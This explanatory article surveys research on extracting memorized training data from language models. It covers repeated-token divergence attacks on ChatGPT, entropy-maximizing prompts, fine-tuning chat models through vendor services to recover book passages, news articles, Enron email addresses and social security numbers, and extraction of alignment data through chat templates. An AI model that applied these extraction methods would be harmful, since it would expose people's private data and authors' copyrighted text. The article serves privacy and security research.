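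Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI examined the model's privacy before launch, because the published descriptions of GPT-4 and Copilot both have sections on privacy. They argue that such an examination could easily have found no problem. They recommend also testing the base model, where the standard method works. Only OpenAI could have done this for ChatGPT, because it had not released the base model.

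An audit of only the base model can overstate what the chat model has memorized, because it would include passages that pretraining stored even if later tuning had erased them. An auditor needs to test both models, and still has to find a way to make the chat model continue text before concluding anything from its failure to reproduce a passage.

### Why repetition might have this effect

The researchers base their explanation on pretraining, when developers join many documents into one long sequence with a special marker between them. The text after a marker is unrelated to the text before it, so the model learns to ignore what came before. A user who could type that marker into ChatGPT might get it to ignore the conversation and start writing a random web page, but OpenAI doesn't let users enter it.

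A long run of one token may have a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues tested this idea on LLaMA 7B, whose weights they had, by comparing the model's internal state at each repeated word with its state at the marker that opens a sequence. The two states became more alike as the number of repetitions grew, but ordinary text showed no such trend. They present the idea as a suspicion, and it doesn't explain why LLaMA 7B, which also diverges when it repeats a word, doesn't then emit training data.

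Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out much more of the mechanism in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in Mistral 7B. It involves attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Models of this type give the first token of any sequence a very large weight, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help the model write fluently.

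In Llama 2, the sink forms like this:

1. In the first layer, the parts of the network that handle attention strongly favour tokens different from the one they are processing. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and this marks it out.
2. In an early layer, one or two particular neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to that token's internal state.
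3. Later layers give the token a large weight because of those values.

A long run of identical tokens disrupts the first step, because each token has almost nothing but copies of itself to attend to and so looks like a first token. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the internal state of its last token approaches that of the same token standing alone. The same neurons then fire as for a first token, and the model treats a word in the middle of a conversation as the start of a text. This took 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

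They tested this explanation by switching the neurons off, which removed the large values for both the true first token and the repeated ones. They also wrote a small patch that holds the neuron at its normal level after the first token. With the patch, Llama 1 kept repeating the word as instructed. No score moved by more than two points across five standard benchmarks and three models.

Attention sinks explain the divergence fairly well, but they hardly explain the leaking. Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how attention sinks lead to training data, and they didn't test ChatGPT. Their main example of a leak is a Pythia model's paragraph on 3D printing, which they describe as a rephrasing of a web page in its training data. That paragraph would fail the 50-token test by a wide margin, and any model with some knowledge of 3D printing could have written it.

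### The patch, and other companies' models

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Others came across the odd behaviour in early August but didn't realise that the text was training data.

By the time the preprint appeared in November, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that contained a repeated single token, according to Dropbox's engineering blog post *Bye Bye Bye*. *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried the method. *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*, also from 404 Media, reports that ChatGPT was soon flagging such requests as a breach of its terms of service.

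A filter on prompts, like Copilot's filter on outputs, doesn't change the weights. In their post for general readers, the researchers distinguish patching an exploit, here the repetition, from patching a vulnerability, here the model's memorization of the text. According to the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI has patched this attack, but the general problem of divergence remains. One reason to believe this is that Yona and colleagues could activate the same neurons in Llama 2 with sequences in which no token repeats. A filter that looks for repetition would let those sequences through, though Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often they release training data.

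OpenAI could fairly argue that the method never worked well on any other model. It failed on GPT-4, although the same researchers extracted memorized text from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it to complete text. All 12 open models they tried diverged, some of them most of the time, but almost never into training data. LLaMA 65B diverged into training data in fewer than 0.14 percent of cases.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 percent of the tokens in those replies were copies of known text. The copies came from 23 documents, and the attempts cost \$113. This shows that ChatGPT was not the only production model whose chat behaviour hid memorized text, but the result is far too small to estimate how much Gemini had stored.

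Nasr and colleagues can only speculate about why ChatGPT output so much more of its training text. OpenAI may have trained it on the same pretraining data many times, which makes a small, cheap model more capable. They tested models that other researchers had trained for between one and 44 passes over a dataset, and could extract a larger fraction of the data from models trained for more passes.

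### Confusing a model on purpose

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) looked for a more systematic way than repetition to make a model diverge. They first gave Llama 2 70B, a base model, 500 different repetition requests, and it diverged on 78 percent of them. They noticed that before the model recited training text, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens.

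They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{u} p_u \log_2 p_u,$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that the model gives to token $u$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and about 6.6 bits when 100 tokens are equally likely. This fits the idea of a document boundary, because the start of a new document is where almost anything could come next.

The evidence linking high entropy to memorized text is uneven. When Ko and colleagues prompted models with random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits just before a memorized passage, slightly above the 6.10 at the start of replies that contained none. The gap was much larger in models that they had fine-tuned first, 7.21 against 3.81. They claim only that high entropy seems to be necessary for memorized text to appear, and that often no such text follows it.

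Their method searches for short token strings that keep the model as uncertain as possible about each next token. The search needs the model's weights, so a ChatGPT user couldn't run it. On Llama 2 70B, 22.2 percent of the replies to these strings contained an exact 50-token copy of text in public training corpora. The rate was 0.2 percent for plain repetition and 10.8 percent for random tokens.

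Chat models were harder. Ko and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on 1,998 questions paired with answers to other questions, which was meant to loosen its alignment training and confuse it further. They also left out the chat format, so that the model received the string as raw text. These are the shares of 500 replies that contained a copy:

| Chat model | Exact | Up to 5 tokens different | Up to 10 tokens different |
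|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-Instruct 70B | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B | 2.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.0% | 5.4% | 8.6% |

Repetition scored zero on all three. The paper's introduction gives the most lenient figures, 18.8 and 10.6 percent. The rates for exact copies are about a third and a quarter of those. Some of the near-copies are weak evidence of memorization, such as the standard text of a software download page with a different file size filled in. Others are clearly recitation, such as a long passage about the 2010 football World Cup that differs from its source by a few words.

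Allowing five changed tokens roughly triples the count for the two Llama 3 models but raises it by only about a seventh for the base version of Llama 2. Chat models may tend to reproduce memorized text with small errors, in which case an exact search underestimates how much they have memorized by more than it does for base models. Fine-tuning may equally have introduced the errors, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

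Tests on Llama 2-Chat partly separate the effect of the prompts from that of fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, prompts chosen to confuse the model produced exact copies of training text in 1.2 percent of replies, the same rate as random tokens. With fine-tuning, the rate was 3.0 percent for the chosen prompts and 2.4 percent for random tokens, a difference of three replies in 500. Most of the increase on this model came from slightly changing its weights, and hardly any came from the confusing prompts.

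## Fine-tuning chat models to complete text again

Fine-tuning was more effective than confusing prompts at extracting training text from Llama 2-Chat, and it also works on ChatGPT. Users can't change ChatGPT's weights directly, but in August 2023 OpenAI began selling developers a service that fine-tunes GPT-3.5 on examples they upload and lets them query the result. In a second experiment, alongside the one with repeated words, Nasr and colleagues used this service to try to turn the chat model back into something like a base model.

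### A thousand examples for three dollars

Each training example was a conversation in which the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the reply was the whole document. Nasr and colleagues made two sets of 1,000 examples, one from random documents in the Pile and the other from passages that ChatGPT had recited in the repetition experiment. Fine-tuning cost \$3 for GPT-3.5 and \$30 for GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them limited research access.

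They then gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the replies for 50-token runs that appeared in their 9-terabyte corpus but not in the fine-tuning examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, whose weights are public. These are the shares of output tokens that belonged to copied passages:

| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After random documents | After recited passages | Non-chat version |
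|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% | none tested |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% |

The non-chat version is the instruct model for GPT-3.5 and the base model for Llama 2.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on recited passages raised the share of its replies containing at least one copied passage from 0.3 percent to 23.7 percent. On average, the copying began at token 71 of the reply. The median copied passage was about 500 characters long, and the longest was 2,610.

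The share of copied tokens rose 210-fold. Nasr and colleagues also report an increase of over 900-fold, which seems to be calculated from the 0.02 percent that the chat model scored in their earlier, larger test. Neither figure is precise, since the instruct model scored 2.48 percent in this test and 0.85 percent in the earlier one.

### Old text or new text

Fine-tuning might have stopped the model from answering like an assistant, so that it again reproduced passages already stored in its weights. Or the model might have learned new text from the fine-tuning examples and repeated it. Only the first explanation would show that alignment training had left the passages in place.

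Almost none of the copied text came from the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did not output any 50-token runs from the recited passages it had trained on. GPT-4 did so for 94 of 195,382 different runs, and those were gibberish lists of two-letter strings in alphabetical order. A thousand documents can't teach a model the wording of other documents, so the copied passages must have been in the weights before fine-tuning.

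Nasr and colleagues also held back some of the recited passages and gave the fine-tuned models their beginnings. The models completed the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75 percent of these passages. The unmodified chat model did so for 3.5 percent in a similar test, which used a different selection of passages and longer prompts.

The Llama 2 results support the same conclusion, and in this case the base and chat models certainly share their pretraining. The base model copied memorized text and the chat model never did. Fine-tuning the chat model restored some copying, at a rate no higher than the base model's.

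But fine-tuning on recited passages made GPT-3.5 copy almost seven times as much as the instruct model, so it can't only have removed a habit and probably also taught a new one. Every example in that set showed the model continuing a prompt with something it had memorized, and the model apparently learned to do this in general. Fine-tuning on random documents in exactly the same format had only a quarter of the effect. The 16.87 percent therefore measures how readily the fine-tuned model recites, and is a poor measure of how much text it has memorized.

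The fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B produced memorized text at only about a third of the base model's rate. Alignment training may have erased some of the missing text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. Nasr and colleagues think a stronger method might recover more. They didn't know how OpenAI's service fine-tunes a model, and their substitute may have worked less well.

### Chosen books and news articles

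Once a model completes text again, a user can choose which text to ask for. Nasr and colleagues gave fine-tuned models the beginnings of excerpts from published books, 315 tokens long on average. GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for about 4 percent of the excerpts and the next 75 for 2.5 percent. GPT-4 reproduced the next 50 for about 6 percent. These rates are lower bounds for books in the training data, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the books the models had trained on. The passages are short compared with those other researchers later recovered by fine-tuning on plot summaries.

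They then tried the articles from the *New York Times* lawsuit, giving the model the title and first 400 characters of each. The fine-tuned GPT-4 continued many of them word for word. It did worse on randomly selected *Times* articles from the same period, so the success rate on the lawsuit articles doesn't represent *Times* articles in general. The newspaper's lawyers may have picked articles that ChatGPT was known to reproduce, which could explain the difference.

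The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models stopped after a few tokens whenever they began to reproduce an article from the lawsuit. Nasr and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an output filter for those articles to GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned GPT-4 had no such filter. Users could therefore see the articles with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 because of the filter, not because of a difference in the weights.

### Email addresses that a model had forgotten

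Alignment training hides text on purpose, but a model can also lose text by accident, because training on new data makes a neural network worse at what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning can recover personal information lost this way.

They built the forgetting into their experiment. They trained GPT-2 models on a collection of documents containing personal details and then on Wikipedia text, until the models rarely gave a correct detail when asked. Next they fine-tuned each model on 30 of the original pairs, such as a name and an email address, and asked it for the others. The largest GPT-2 gave these shares of correct answers:

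| Detail requested | Before fine-tuning | After 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any email address from the Enron emails | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside Enron's own domain | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in European human rights cases | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The Enron emails are half a million messages that a US regulator made public after the company collapsed. Many staff addresses are the person's name followed by "enron.com", so a model that has learned the pattern can guess them. Chen and colleagues therefore added the row that leaves these addresses out, which cut the rate by about 90%. The social security numbers are the most convincing result, because a model can't guess a nine-digit number from a username. The model produced about 34 of the 1,618 numbers.

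Chen and colleagues also put example pairs in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, which leaves the weights unchanged and helps show how much guesswork contributes. With five examples, the second-largest GPT-2 gave 18 percent of all the Enron addresses correctly. It never gave more than 0.4 percent of those from other domains, however many examples it received. After fine-tuning on 20 pairs, the figures were 32 percent and 2.1 percent. The extra addresses from other domains are hard to explain unless the model still had some trace of them.

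To find the trace, Chen and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2's internal states before forgetting, after forgetting and after fine-tuning. Forgetting changed the last layer most and the earlier ones little, and fine-tuning brought the last layer close to its original state. This comparison measures how similarly the model handles name-and-address pairs in general, not whether individual addresses returned. This small model recovered only 1.4 percent of the addresses outside Enron.

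Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten Enron pairs, after which it gave 699 of 1,000 addresses correctly. Prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, with or without examples, produced no correct addresses. These figures include the guessable addresses, so the fine-tuned model may have got most of the 699 right only by learning to answer with an Enron address in the usual form.

The results for Llama 2 7B are some evidence against that explanation. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, it answered with an address 98 percent of the time and never got one right. Meta had said it tried to keep sites full of personal information out of the training data, and Chen and colleagues suppose that this excluded the Enron emails. If so, the model got no addresses right by guessing alone. But a model that had learned the pattern should have guessed a few correctly by luck, so perhaps the fine-tuning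 had hardly worked.

IAPP's *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI* reports that Rui Zhu, one of the researchers, also used fine-tuning to get the addresses of more than 30 *New York Times* employees from GPT-3.5. Business Today (2023) reported that the work addresses were correct for 80 percent of the employees tested. Employers usually give staff addresses in a standard form, so this figure has the same weakness as the Enron one.

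### How ordinary fine-tuning brings out earlier text

The fine-tuning in these experiments was deliberate, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that ordinary further training can also make earlier text easier to extract. They inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two newer models on it. They saved a copy of each model after every tenth of training and prompted each copy with 25,000 random snippets from the web.

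Some addresses could be extracted only from a later copy of the model, although it had not seen them again in the meantime. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. To check whether these addresses would have emerged anyway, they repeated the later training with different data. They tested four addresses seven times each, and the address became extractable in about 36 percent of the attempts. This means the particular data mattered, but no single batch was essential.

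A model that has seen john.mccarthy@gmail.com once may start to produce it after training on text about other people called John, because of the shared fragment. When the researchers removed the later training text that contained the same names and retrained, the model stopped producing 167 of 177 such addresses.

This complicates the use of fine-tuning as a test. GPT-2 had no chat training to undo, so the later training must have strengthened a faint memory or supplied part of the address. Fine-tuning data can contribute a lot to recovering a short string, but little to recovering a 500-character passage that shares no long run of text with the examples. The copying from GPT-3.5 is therefore much better evidence of what was already in the weights than a recovered email address is.

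Borkar and colleagues also retrained models from scratch on different amounts of data. They extracted 283 addresses from a model trained on all the addresses and 57 from one trained on half. Adding addresses also made those already in the dataset easier to extract. The first tenth were extracted up to 7.5 times as often when the model was also trained on the other nine tenths.

Removing addresses from the training data could also expose others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address the model had revealed, retrained without them and prompted the new model in the same way. It produced addresses that the old one had not. They deleted those too, and new addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, they retrained five times on the full data, and the models trained with deletions always revealed more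 new addresses than the full-data models did.

The newly exposed addresses had been about as predictable to the original model as the ones already extracted from it, which suggests that they had been close to extraction from the start. Retraining without a text is the surest way to remove it, and it worked here for each deleted address, but it didn't protect the people whose addresses remained in the training data. The evidence covers only email addresses, which share names and domains unusually often.

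### Text that alignment training adds

Models can also memorize text from the later stages of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining. A model given only the opening marker tends to write a question itself, then answer it.

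They collected a million such outputs from OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its full training data, and compared them with the 939,000 question-and-answer pairs from its supervised tuning. Judged by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, hardly any output was close enough to a training pair to count as a copy. When they instead compared the texts using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, they found at least ten times as much memorized data.

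The larger count uses a looser definition of memorization. In one match, the model had reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed all four wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The two texts scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning and 0.70 for similarity by edits. Most readers would call that a copy, but a problem with the same wording and different numbers could also score highly without being near-verbatim. The scores were also fairly high without the template, averaging 0.857 when the model received only the marker that separates documents, compared with 0.892 with the template.

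Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B gives cleaner evidence. Its developers trained the base model Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems. Given the start of its template, the model wrote out some of the training questions word for word, including one about the quotient of two polynomials. Barbero and colleagues measured the probability of each of the 142,770 training questions before and after the reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, and some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

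Qwen 2.5 7B is close to a reference model here because it had the same pretraining and lacked only the reinforcement learning. If its pretraining data already contained some of the questions, that can't explain why their probability rose after reinforcement learning. A probability of $10^{-5}$ still means only one success in 100,000 attempts.

Barbero and colleagues were surprised, because this kind of training rewards the answer and never directly rewards the model for writing the question. They offer a speculative explanation, which they work out for supervised tuning that trains only on the answers. Let $Q$ be a question, $A$ its answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the size of a training step. A step that makes $A$ more likely after $Q$ also changes the log-probability of $Q$ by approximately

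$$\Delta \log P(Q) \;\approx\; \eta \,\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q).$$

Each gradient is the direction of weight change that raises one of the two probabilities fastest. If the directions partly agree, the product is positive, and the question becomes more likely as a side effect. Barbero and colleagues do not settle what causes the increase under reinforcement learning.

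Some of this text may have entered the model before tuning, since the examples that OLMo 2 reproduced best tended to have similar text in its earlier training data. The method also requires control over the template, which companies such as OpenAI add to each conversation themselves, so it doesn't work directly on their models. Still, a developer who tests a chat model only for pretraining text would miss any text the model memorized during tuning.

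### What the fine-tuning services did

Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged the findings on GPT-3.5. After the press reported Zhu's emails, the company stressed that it opposes requests for private data, according to IBTimes UK's *New Study Links OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo To Alarming Privacy Threats*. Chen and colleagues found no effective protection in OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 or Microsoft's service for Llama 2. OpenAI screened the examples that customers uploaded to its experimental GPT-4 service, but other researchers had already bypassed that check.

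Screening fine-tuning data seems a poor defence against this attack. The random documents that Nasr and colleagues used from the Pile contained nothing objectionable, and a customer might upload similar text to teach a model a house style. Nasr and colleagues expected that OpenAI would have to change the service substantially to prevent this kind of extraction.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to new work, a change it announced to developers on 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. According to a notice quoted in a customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and nobody can after that. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and the notice doesn't mention extraction. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the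 models they are based on. Companies that publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, can't prevent fine-tuning, because anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

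## Fine-tuning on plot summaries brings back whole passages of books

In the book test by Nasr and colleagues, the fine-tuned models received the opening of an excerpt and sometimes completed the next few lines. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recovered far longer passages without giving the models any opening words. They fine-tuned newer chat models to turn a plot summary into a page of prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Some outputs reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of a copyrighted novel.

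### From a summary to a page of the novel

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a summary about half as long as each excerpt. The summary named the characters, included whether the narration was in the first or third person, and followed the original order of the sentences. In each fine-tuning example, the user provided the summary and asked for an excerpt of a given length in the style and voice of a named author, and the reply was the author's actual text. A company that sells a writing assistant might reasonably train a model on the same task.

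Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's services. DeepSeek-V3.1 has public weights, so they fine-tuned it themselves using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors, all published before the models' training data ended. For 30 books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. The other 51, by 32 authors, included *Coraline*, *Twilight* and Yuval Noah Harari's history *Sapiens*. For these, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, which gave 5,736 examples.

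The prompts contained almost no actual book text, though Liu and colleagues describe them as containing none. The summaries often repeated a phrase from the excerpt, and on average they contained about 20 percent of its content words and 57 percent of its names. The researchers checked whether closer summaries brought back longer passages. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of overlap all had correlations below 0.09 with the longest match. The wording of a summary therefore explains almost nothing about which passages came back, although the level of detail may still matter, since every summary was detailed.

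Only someone who has the book could write such summaries. In that respect, the test resembles the one for discoverable memorization, in which the tester has the training data.

### How the coverage measure works

Liu and colleagues call their measure book memorization coverage, or bmc@k, where k is the shortest run of matching words that counts. They set k to 5 and calculate the score for a book like this:

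1. For each excerpt, the fine-tuned model receives the summary and writes 100 outputs, with random sampling.
2. A program looks for every run of five or more consecutive words, ignoring punctuation, that an output shares with any part of the book.
3. The program discards the parts of a run that repeat five or more words of the prompt. If fewer than five words remain together, it discards those too.
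4. It marks the remaining words of the book as covered.
5. After the last output for the last excerpt, it calculates what share of the book's words it has marked.

If the book has $|B|$ words, and $c_j$ is 1 when at least one output covers word $j$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{bmc@}5 = \frac{100}{|B|}\sum_{j=1}^{|B|} c_j,$$

as a percentage. In the researchers' example from *The Handmaid's Tale*, a summary mentions "a return to traditional values". The model's output contains the same five words, and so does the novel, but the program doesn't count them because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

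A word counts as covered even if only one output in 100 contained it. The average book had about 300 excerpts, so each model wrote about 30,000 outputs per book, roughly 100 times the length of the book itself. If a model has a 1 percent chance of using a particular five-word phrase each time it describes a scene, the chance that the phrase appears at least once in 100 outputs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. The score therefore measures how much of the book a very persistent tester could collect with the book at hand for comparison, not how much any single reply contained.

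### What the fine-tuned models wrote

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored an average of 7.36 percent on the 81 books, and no copied run exceeded 26 words. It followed the instruction rather than refusing, and wrote new prose about the same events, which is what a request for an excerpt in somebody's style normally means. Liu and colleagues measured only GPT-4o in full at this stage because of the cost, but a preliminary test showed the same behaviour in the other two models.

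Fine-tuning on Murakami changed the results for other authors' books a great deal. These are some of GPT-4o's scores:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run in one output (words) | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 | 106 |
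| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |

Each prompt asked for 300 to 500 words, so a run of 467 words means the model recited almost its entire answer. The researchers also report a "memorized block" of 3,761 words from *The Hunger Games*. A block is a stretch of the book in which every word is covered. A program can piece it together from many outputs, so no user would have received this one in a single reply.

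Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training author and test author, and coverage differed by an average of 3 percent from the results with Murakami, so the effect was not specific to him. Coverage depended mostly on the book and rose with its number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70). This probably explains why average coverage was higher for the cross-author books (48.5 percent) than for the same-author ones (35.2 percent), since the cross-author list has more bestsellers.

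The models often recited passages that the prompt had not described. Of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, compared with 21.1 percent for Gemini and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek. Given a summary of a scene in *The Remains of the Day* in which two butlers argue about whether dignity is inborn, DeepSeek reproduced a passage from several pages later in which the narrator defines dignity. Models reproduced one excerpt of *Midnight's Children* in response to 23 different summaries.

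These misplaced passages are good evidence of memorization, because the prompt described a different scene. They also weaken the objection that a user would need the book to extract it, since some passages appear without the user asking for them. Someone who fine-tunes a model to imitate a novelist might publish the novelist's own sentences without realising it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models organise memorized text by meaning. In 42.5 percent of cases, the recited excerpt was among the tenth of the book most similar to the summary, compared with 9.7 percent for a random excerpt. This shows that a prompt about dignity, for example, tends to bring out passages about dignity, but it is weaker evidence of how the weights store those passages.

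### How much of the score is ordinary phrases

Five-word runs are easy to write by accident. Among the words that counted as covered in the cross-author tests, 76.6 percent belonged to runs of five to nine words:

| Longest run covering the word | Murakami to other authors | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
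| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6 percent as evidence that coverage doesn't come from short generic matches, but it shows this for only some of the coverage. Multiplying by the average coverage shows that runs of at least 20 words made up only about 6 percent of a typical cross-author book and about 1 percent of a typical same-author book.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Pairs of unrelated books had an average score of 0.9 percent. Comparing each book with what a fine-tuned model wrote from summaries of a different book gave 11.1 percent. Both are far below the scores for text written from the book's own summaries, and the researchers conclude that those higher scores reflect memorization.

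The 11.1 percent is probably too low a baseline. A model given the right summary has to write about the same people doing the same things in the same order, so it will use more of the book's ordinary phrases than a model writing about something else. The 11.1 percent is higher than the 7.36 percent that GPT-4o scored with the correct summaries before fine-tuning, so learning to write like a novelist evidently raises the score even when the model has nothing to recite.

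The results for individual books suggest how high the coverage score can go without long copying. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o never wrote more than 20 consecutive words from nine of the 81 books. Its coverage of those nine ranged from 20 to 47 percent and averaged 33 percent, close to the same-author average for all three models. DeepSeek reached 57.7 percent on *The Girl on the Train*, with no run longer than 24 words. The score can't show whether the models memorized these books imperfectly and changed a word every few words, much as the GPT-Neo models did under MemFree's filter, or simply wrote plausible sentences.

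*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026) disputes the measure behind the claims of near-total memorization. It accepts that any valid sign of memorization must come from earlier training, because the test book isn't in the fine-tuning data, but it disagrees about which matches are valid signs.

A better standard would be a book the model could not have seen, like the newer one Cooper and colleagues used to set their threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. When they tested *Killer Instinct* the same way, its scores overlapped almost entirely with the newer book's, and they found effectively no memorization. Liu and colleagues tested only books from before the training cutoff, so they have no comparable figure for a new novel.

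The long runs don't have this problem. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest copied run in any of the 81 books was 26 words. Afterwards, it copied at least 100 consecutive words from each of 34 books in a single output, and 27 of those were by authors other than the one whose books it had trained on. The summaries could not have supplied such runs, because they shared so few words with the text. In *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of the book.

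The long runs alone still support the central claim that fine-tuning on one author can make a model recite long passages by others. The statement that models reproduce "up to 85-90%" of a book is less secure, because it also counts short runs. The highest figures come from a few books, and even for those, long runs cover less. Gemini's coverage of *Sapiens* was 85.1 percent, but runs of 50 words or more covered 41.6 percent of the book. In all but five of the 243 combinations of book and model, such runs made up no more than about a third of the covered words.

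Counting only long runs of matching words can also understate how much text a model reproduced, since a copy with one wrong word in every 15 would contain no such runs. Google's recitation filter lowered some Gemini scores by stopping the output.

### Which training texts bring the books back

Murakami's novels are under copyright and probably in the pretraining data of all three models. To see which of these facts mattered, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on two other datasets and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. One dataset came from Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain. The other was 5,736 short stories written by a GPT model and credited to an invented author, Joann Barrera.

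In all three models, fine-tuning on Woolf brought back about as much of the novel as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on the synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs, a result Liu and colleagues call "near-zero extraction" in their ICML 2026 abstract.

The second result shows that the task alone isn't responsible, since the model learned to expand summaries in both cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with pretraining. Woolf's novels are all over the web, so a model is likely to have memorized parts of them. In each example, it then sees a summary followed by text it has already memorized, and it learns to answer summaries by reciting. It can't learn this from stories written after its pretraining. Similarly, recited passages had worked much better than random documents as fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5.

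The training texts differ in style as well as overlap. Woolf wrote literary prose, and the machine-written stories don't read like *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on recent human fiction that no model had seen would separate the two explanations, and testing a second book would show whether the result is general. Either way, a tester who had fine-tuned GPT-4o only on the synthetic stories would have found little trace of Margaret Atwood's novel, though the same model reproduced 425 words of it after training on Murakami.

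All three models recited much the same parts of each book. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of words that both covered by the number that either covered. Pairs of models reached 90 to 97 percent of the agreement between two halves of a single model's own outputs. Liu and colleagues infer that the companies used largely the same training data. This is plausible, but some of the agreement would appear anyway, because every model can easily write common phrases. The study's random comparison shuffled the covered words around the book, which doesn't account for common phrases.

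They also tried to find out whether the models had learned the books from full copies or from excerpts on websites. They searched two collections of web text, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for each book's 50 longest runs. With exact matching, 61 percent of the runs were missing, but only 26 percent were missing when they ignored capitals and punctuation. For runs longer than 150 words, the figures were about 90 percent and 13 percent.

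So most of the long passages were on the web in nearly the same form. At least one passage counted as missing, from *Divergent*, was there too, on a page whose formatting interrupted the text. Of the 81 books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections, but this shows only that full copies were available. The source matters to authors and courts, but it matters less to the question of what the weights contain, since a model that recites 400 words of a novel must have stored them whichever copy it was trained on.

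### The same books at three stages of one model

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can test GPT-4o or Gemini as they were before alignment training, so those experiments can't show how much the training changed. Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned chat model of Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the same books in the base model, in the chat model that Meta made from it, and in the chat model after they had fine-tuned it on Murakami:

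| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After Meta's instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

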